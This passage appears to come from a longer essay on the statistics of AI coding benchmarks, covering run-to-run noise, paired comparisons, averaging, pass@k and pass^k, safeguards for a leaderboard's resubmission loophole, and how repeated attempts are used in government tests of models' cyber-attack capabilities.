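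NVIDIA published clearer details of its IOI result, but the result supports the claim slightly less strongly. Nobody outside the company supervised the run, and at least one of the five later runs would have lost to Xu Qiwen. The result also depends more on the submission cap. On the 2025 problems, Ultra-CC scored about 40% lower with one submission than with 50. A cap of one would lower human scores too, but nobody has measured by how much, so the result supports a claim about solvers with 50 submissions and the IOI's detailed feedback.

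CodeElo's method is better for tracking progress than for declaring a winner. It covers dozens of contests, so one lucky problem affects the result less than it would in a single final. But it compares models with people who competed earlier and under time pressure that the models did not have. An evaluator can use it to support the claim that a model would rank near a certain percentile, if they fix the contests and the order of submissions in advance.

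Some would object that none of these contests is fair while one side can use hundreds of chips. One reply is that there is no obvious way to make the hardware equal. A person's brain uses very little power, but a finalist has also spent years training, and it is unclear how to convert either into a number of chips. Someone who needs a problem solved by the evening may care only whether the system can do it by then at an acceptable price.

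This reply works for comparisons between people and systems, as long as the operator reports the computation. It is much weaker when the contest also ranks AI systems against each other, because their computation can be measured in a common unit, and a company with 760 chips could beat a company with ten even if both used the same model. A platform that wants both kinds of ranking could keep the same attempt and time limits for everyone and add a fixed computation budget for the AI entrants alone.

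The AI systems in these contests all used parallel samples, a selector, the judge's feedback, or some combination of them, so the results do not measure a model on its own. None of the contests compared a single sample from a model with people's first submissions. The results therefore show that AI systems can beat the best human programmers at contests, but not how often a single program from the same models would be right.

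## One run, the average of many runs, or the best of many

A contest result stands even if the winner was lucky, but readers use a leaderboard to predict how a model will do next time. One submission per problem measures this, but imprecisely. If a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem, its only verdict on CodeArena is a coin toss. Some of this luck cancels out over a whole run. How much remains depends on the number of problems and how many of them the model solves only some of the time.

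### Two kinds of noise

A model's pass rate would change somewhat if the model ran again on the same problems, and it would also change if the platform had picked other problems of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first effect prediction noise and the second data noise.

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving problem i on one try, and N the number of problems. If the tries at different problems are independent, the variance of the pass rate from run to run is:

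Prediction variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

Each problem adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the number of solved problems. This term is 0.25 for a problem that the model solves half the time and zero for one that it always or never solves. Dividing the sum of these terms by N² gives the variance of the pass rate.

Data noise comes from differences in difficulty, because a platform that draws its problems at random may happen to draw easy ones:

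Data variance = (variance of pᵢ across problems) / N

The two variances add up to p̄(1 − p̄)/N, where p̄ is the model's average chance of success. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the true one.

An evaluator can estimate the total from a single run by using the measured pass rate for p̄. But one run doesn't show how much of the total comes from each source. Three very different models could each average 50% on 256 problems, with these standard errors in percentage points:

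| Chance of solving each problem | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every problem | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on the rest | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 on half, 0 on the rest | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Only prediction noise matters to someone interested in just these 256 problems. Wang's example is a driving test with published questions. Most readers want to know how a model would do on other problems, so they need the total noise. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accordingly treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population. It also recommends a different calculation when the questions come in related groups, because an evaluator learns less from ten variants of one problem than from ten unrelated problems.

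### The gap at the top of CodeArena's leaderboard

On the July 2024 leaderboard, DeepSeek-Coder led GPT-4o by 90.63% to 89.06%. The pass rates that Du and colleagues published suggest that the set had 256 problems, which would make the lead only four problems (232 to 228).

The standard error of DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate is √(0.906 × 0.094 / 256), or about 1.8 points, which is more than the 1.6-point gap between it and GPT-4o. The standard error of GPT-4o's pass rate is about 2.0 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.8² + 2.0²), or 2.7 points.

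Both models had the same problems, so an unusually easy selection would have raised both scores. This calculation ignores that because it treats the two sets of problems as independent random samples. A paired comparison accounts for it by comparing the models' results problem by problem. Problems that both models solved, or both failed, don't affect the gap. If DeepSeek-Coder alone solved b of the N problems and GPT-4o alone solved c, the gap is (b − c)/N and its standard error is about √(b + c)/N.

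The leaderboard shows only that b − c = 4. Three of the possible combinations are:

| Solved only by DeepSeek-Coder | Solved only by GPT-4o | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 points | 12.5% |
| 14 | 10 | 1.9 points | 54% |
| 28 | 24 | 2.8 points | 68% |

The last column is calculated as if every disagreement were a coin toss. For example, four tosses all favour the same model with probability 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. The last row shows the largest possible disagreement, because GPT-4o failed only 28 problems and DeepSeek-Coder 24.

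The middle row is probably the most accurate. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For the two leaders, the paired standard error would be 1.8 to 2.0 points.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Even the first row misses that threshold, so no combination of results could show that DeepSeek-Coder was the better model. Larger gaps on the same leaderboard are significant. GPT-4o solved 38 more problems than third-place Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a lead of more than four standard errors even without pairing.

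Pairing is impractical for leaderboards because the standard error applies to a pair of models, so a platform can't print it beside one model's name. CodeArena's 18 scored models form 153 pairs. Wang suggests that whoever runs a benchmark should calculate and publish the noise for all pairs. This requires results for every problem, which CodeArena already stores.

### How much scores change between runs

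An evaluator needs only two runs to estimate prediction noise. If a model has chance p of solving a problem, its verdicts on that problem differ between the two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the number of changed verdicts therefore estimates the sum of p(1 − p) over all problems, which is the sum in the formula for prediction variance.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, compared a coding model with and without feedback from a simulated user. The feedback began only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts in both runs took place under identical conditions. Between these first attempts, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. Halving 113 to get the variance of one run gives a standard deviation of √56.5/980, or 0.8 percentage points. At the same rate of change, a run on 256 problems would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the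 size of the gap between CodeArena's leaders.

The true figure for WatchPoint may be higher, because its tasks are grouped into projects and the changes within a project may not be independent. In one project, the first-attempt pass rate was 30% in one run and zero in the other.

These runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose the most probable next word and produce the same text every time. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word it chooses. These differences depend partly on what other requests the computer is processing.

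In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on a larger scale. They ran each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperatures ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that an improvement of two or three points based on single runs may be noise.

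One of their examples shows how a small difference grows. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same bug produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Such agents take many steps, and their runs can diverge at any of them. CodeArena's models wrote one short program per problem, so their scores may have varied less from run to run than the agents' did. But Du and colleagues ran the open models at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their output.

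Most of the noise comes from a limited number of borderline tasks, as the formula predicts. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Single runs can still rank models correctly when the models' scores are far enough apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents in three rounds of tasks on making software faster. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round. Only adjacent agents in the middle of the ranking swapped places. The rating swings of hundreds of points in *When Elo Lies* came partly from using only eight contests.

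### Averaging complete runs

Averaging several complete runs reduces prediction noise without changing what the score measures. With R runs, the prediction variance is divided by R, and the expected score is still the one-try pass rate. Keeping the best of several results gives a different quantity. The model with a 0.9 chance on half of 256 problems and a 0.1 chance on the rest could get any of these scores from the same five runs:

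| Score reported from five runs | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Average of the five pass rates | 50% |
| Highest of the five pass rates | 52.2% |
| Problems solved in at least one run | 70.5% |
| Problems solved in every run | 29.5% |

The second row is the best-of-several-accounts score from the section on accounts, and the third is pass@5. Only the average estimates how often one program from the model will be right. The average's prediction noise is 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 for a single run.

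Averaging does not reduce data noise, which stays at 2.5 points for this model, so the total standard error falls only from 3.1 to 2.6 points. Using the same 1,280 submissions for one run through 1,280 different problems would reduce the error to 1.4 points. New problems are therefore the better use of submissions if the platform has enough good ones.

Repeated runs help more when comparing models, because pairing their results by problem removes the variation in difficulty that the models share. Suppose a second model has the same chance as the first of solving each of the 256 problems. With one run each and no pairing, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 4.4 points. Pairing lowers it to 2.7 points, all of it prediction noise, and averaging five runs of each model lowers it to 1.2.

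Real models have different strengths, so some data noise remains after pairing. Wang found that this remaining noise is usually smaller than the prediction noise, so averaging is worthwhile. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the difference between two models that score around 50% must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, about 8 points with either one, and between 2 and 4 points with both. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a similar combination to compare two versions of an agent. It counts the successes on each task and tests whether the counts rose, so going from one success to two counts as an improvement.

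Detecting a small gap between models takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement. By the same method, detecting a real gap of 1.6 points between CodeArena's two leaders on the same problems would take at most 23 runs of each. If only half of each model's standard error came from prediction noise, six runs of each would be enough.

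As Wang points out, a person can't completely forget their earlier thoughts, so their second try at the same problem is never independent of the first. A steadier human score therefore requires more problems or more people.

### Allowing repeated runs without reopening the loophole

CodeArena could accept several runs from a model without letting operators raise its score by trying again. It would have to fix the number of runs beforehand, keep the verdicts secret until the last run, and count every run.

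Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents operators from stopping when the score happens to be high. An operator who stops after a lucky first run, but averages in a second run after an unlucky one, raises the expected score by 0.2 standard deviations. For the model in the last table, that gain is only 0.4 points, but it comes entirely from luck.

Early verdicts would be a much bigger problem, because after each run the operator could resubmit every accepted program and replace only the failures. The same model's five-run average would rise from 50% to 62%. CodeArena would also have to keep its test cases and the stored solutions private until the last run, since an operator could use them in the same way.

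If the verdicts are hidden, an operator gains nothing by varying the programs, because five different programs with the same chance of success have the same expected average as one program submitted five times. Variety does help under pass@k, where only one program has to work. Choosing each submission from a hundred samples would still raise the average, just as it raises a one-submission score now.

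A platform that counts every run must decide in advance how to treat interrupted ones. A program that crashes or runs out of time should count as a failure. A fault in the platform's equipment is a fair reason to repeat a run, but the platform should decide that before anyone sees the score. If operators could decide, they could discard bad runs.

The runs must also be separate from each other and use the same version of the model, prompt and settings. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) reset the whole environment before every attempt so that database changes from one attempt can't affect later ones. On CodeArena, it would be simplest for the platform to call the model itself, as it does when a user submits a prompt. It could run the prompt five times and publish the average with the number of runs and the standard error.

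### Which measure suits which question

A user who asks for one program and can't easily check it needs to know how often a single answer is right. Other users and evaluators have different questions:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often will one answer be right? | One-try pass rate, averaged over complete runs |
| How often will at least one of k answers be right, if I can recognise it? | pass@k |
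| How often will the system get the same task right every time? | Success on all k tries |
| Can the model do this at all? | Successes out of a stated number of attempts |

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports the first three with k = 3. It describes pass@3 as a measure of capability and success on all three tries as a measure of reliability. For many of the models, the reliability figure is only a half or a third of the capability figure, so the same three runs can produce very different headline scores. On one group of 32 tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an average pass rate of 39.6%. It solved 56.3% of the tasks at least once and 21.9% every time.

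### Success on every try

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure of success on all k tries. The benchmark tests agents that handle customers' requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order, while following a company's rules. A programmer with good tests can discard failed attempts and keep one that works, but an agent's success with one customer doesn't help another whose booking it wrongly cancelled.

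If an agent succeeds c times in n tries at a task, the estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k is estimated as the share of groups of k tries that contain only successes. For an agent with eight successes in ten tries, the estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row is C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252, or about 22%. Its pass@5 estimate is 100%, since any five of the ten tries include at least three successes. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight tries.

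An average pass rate isn't enough to calculate how often a model will succeed on every attempt at a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 18 models made 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of its attempts, and on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had an average only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but succeeded on all 20 attempts for just 17.6% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for Claude, it would have had a 0.03% chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts at a given task. Its actual rate is much higher because it solves many tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time.

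The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. These are the results in one of its settings:

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Google's Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Anthropic's Opus | 68% | 24% |

Opus ranks last in the first column but first in the second. The differences in the first column are only one to three tasks, so they could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depends on k, the number of tries. Gemini was ahead of Grok on success in two tries (24.4% to 16.4%) and in four (12.9% to 6.0%), but behind it in eight.

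For most programming problems, requiring success on every try is stricter than a user needs, because once a model has written a correct program and someone has verified it, the program can be reused. Consistent success matters when a service has the model write new code for every customer, or when an agent changes live data and a failure is hard to undo.

### When a single success is important

Some evaluators need to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports ten attempts by an Anthropic model at a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack three times, which no model had done before. If each attempt has a 30% chance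 of success, a test with one attempt would miss this ability 70% of the time, and a test with ten would miss it about 3% of the time.

Repeated attempts make sense here because an attacker can also try again. AISI's test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. On a well-defended network, a failed first attempt might warn the defenders, in which case the chance of success on one try would be more relevant.

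The number of successes also gives a rough success rate, but ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. This is much stronger evidence of a new ability, since one success is enough to show that the model can do it.

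AISI's hardest test so far, which involves breaking into a better-protected network, produced clearer results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated infrastructure fault stopping its twelfth.

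Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a success rate above about 78%, since a model with a lower rate would do this less than 5% of the time. By the same calculation, twelve failures in a row would rule out only success rates above about 22%. Excluding rare successes takes many more attempts, and an evaluator would need 299 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

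For narrower tasks, AISI reports averages instead. In its April results, it averaged recent models' scores over five runs. A July chart from AISI gives the "average success rate" on 70 tasks, "given 5 attempts per task". The caption alone could be mistaken for pass@5, so evaluators should state whether they averaged the attempts or counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They should also report standard errors with averages. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

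Even very many attempts test only the current version of a model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k does not predict or limit what a model could achieve after further training. For example, the April version of Claude Mythos Preview had been unable to complete the second attack in AISI's May results.
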